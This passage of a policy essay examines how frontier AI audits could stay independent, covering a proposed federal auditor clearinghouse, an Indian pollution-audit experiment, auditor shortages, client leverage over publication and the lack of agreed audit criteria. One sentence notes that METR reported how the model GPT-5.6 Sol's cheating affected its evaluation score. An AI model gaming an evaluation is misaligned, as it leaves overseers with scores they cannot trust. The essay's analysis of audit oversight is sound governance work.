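All five texts let developers choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse choose instead. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from participating developers, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that reporting problems would lose them future work. Part of the fees would help new auditing firms enter the market.

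Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh present their proposal as a response to recent Supreme Court decisions that they believe will erode agencies' independence and expertise. They think Congress should therefore make sure that agencies can still oversee private auditors effectively. But a president who can pressure an expert agency could presumably pressure a federal clearinghouse too, and the choice of auditor would be easy to influence. Publishing the rule for assigning audits, or drawing lots among the qualified firms, would reduce this risk.

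A field experiment in another industry supports the basic idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

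The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the assignment alone would achieve. Pollution also has a legal limit and an established way to measure it. Before an AI clearinghouse could repeat an auditor's work, someone would have to specify the harness, the token budget and the scoring rule.

Another weakness of the clearinghouse is that its fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out and hire its own evaluator. The government could counter this by buying only models that had gone through the clearinghouse. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a smaller version, in which an independent nonprofit would run a pooled fund and set eligibility rules for assessors, including a record of attacking models and strong internal security. The nonprofit would stand between competing companies,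 which might ease the antitrust problem.

### The case for private auditors

Supporters of private auditing expect it to grow and adapt faster than a government agency could. Unlike the European AI Office, a private auditor can make a job offer within days, pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and hire people of any nationality. It can also replace an outdated test when its engineers notice the problem, whereas an agency may have to consult the public first.

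Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues that a market for AI assurance would reward rigor and steadily improving methods, and that governments should help build it before a crisis forces them to act. Fathom has a stake in this because it sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Still, there is good evidence that private testers can do this work well, such as METR's open account of how GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating affected the model's score.

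Competition improves audits only if customers want rigor. A developer buying an audit to satisfy Illinois law may prefer the cheapest firm that qualifies, or the one least likely to find problems. An insurer or a hospital would have more reason to want a demanding audit, but neither is the customer under the Illinois law.

### Too few auditors, too few clients

Moving the checks to private firms does not create more people who can do them. The EU's code of practice adds to the demand for outside evaluators, and CAISI and the European Commission already share SecureBio as a supplier of biological tests. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, lists auditor certification among the things that still need to be developed. Standards organizations have only begun to set up this certification.

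Rules that protect independence make the shortage worse. Under AB 1405, someone who leaves OpenAI's testing team must wait a year before auditing that team's work. By then the company may have released several new models, and the person's knowledge of its methods will be out of date. Without the rule, people could audit work they had recently helped to do. An auditing firm with other clients could have the person audit those clients' models during the year.

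An auditor of frontier AI models may have few clients, because few companies build them. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one that resents a bad report, but an auditor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Banning results-based fees does not help, because the audited company still decides whether to renew the contract the next year. Fixed contracts of several years would make it harder to dismiss an auditor, though the auditor would still have reason to please the company as the contract neared its end.

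Clients also control access, and they can demand a say over publication, as OpenAI did with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies would have less influence over the federally funded research centers that Mingyan Liu proposes as assessors.

### Nothing agreed to audit against

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* observes that an audit needs criteria for the thing it examines as well as for the auditor. The 2026 texts have much more detail on the auditor than on what is being audited. Illinois relies on generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to gather evidence and document the work but not whether ten test attempts are enough to clear a model. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

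The accord's signers agreed to hire external auditors a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due. For at least that month, the auditors will have no common minimum against which to judge the controls. They could use the time to help write one, but they would then be auditing against a standard they had negotiated with their clients.

Without agreed criteria, two good auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer can look for the auditor whose methods suit it. NTIA raises the possibility that auditors could be liable for false assurance, but it would be hard to prove that an auditor had been careless if no standard specified what the audit should have involved.

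An agency could make up for some of this by repeating a sample of the audits itself. If it repeated one in five, chosen at random, an auditor that falsified five reports would have about a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8⁵). A small team could manage that many tests when only a handful of companies need auditing. The team would have to be able to run the tests as well as the auditors can, and the agency would need legal access to the same version of the model that the auditors tested.
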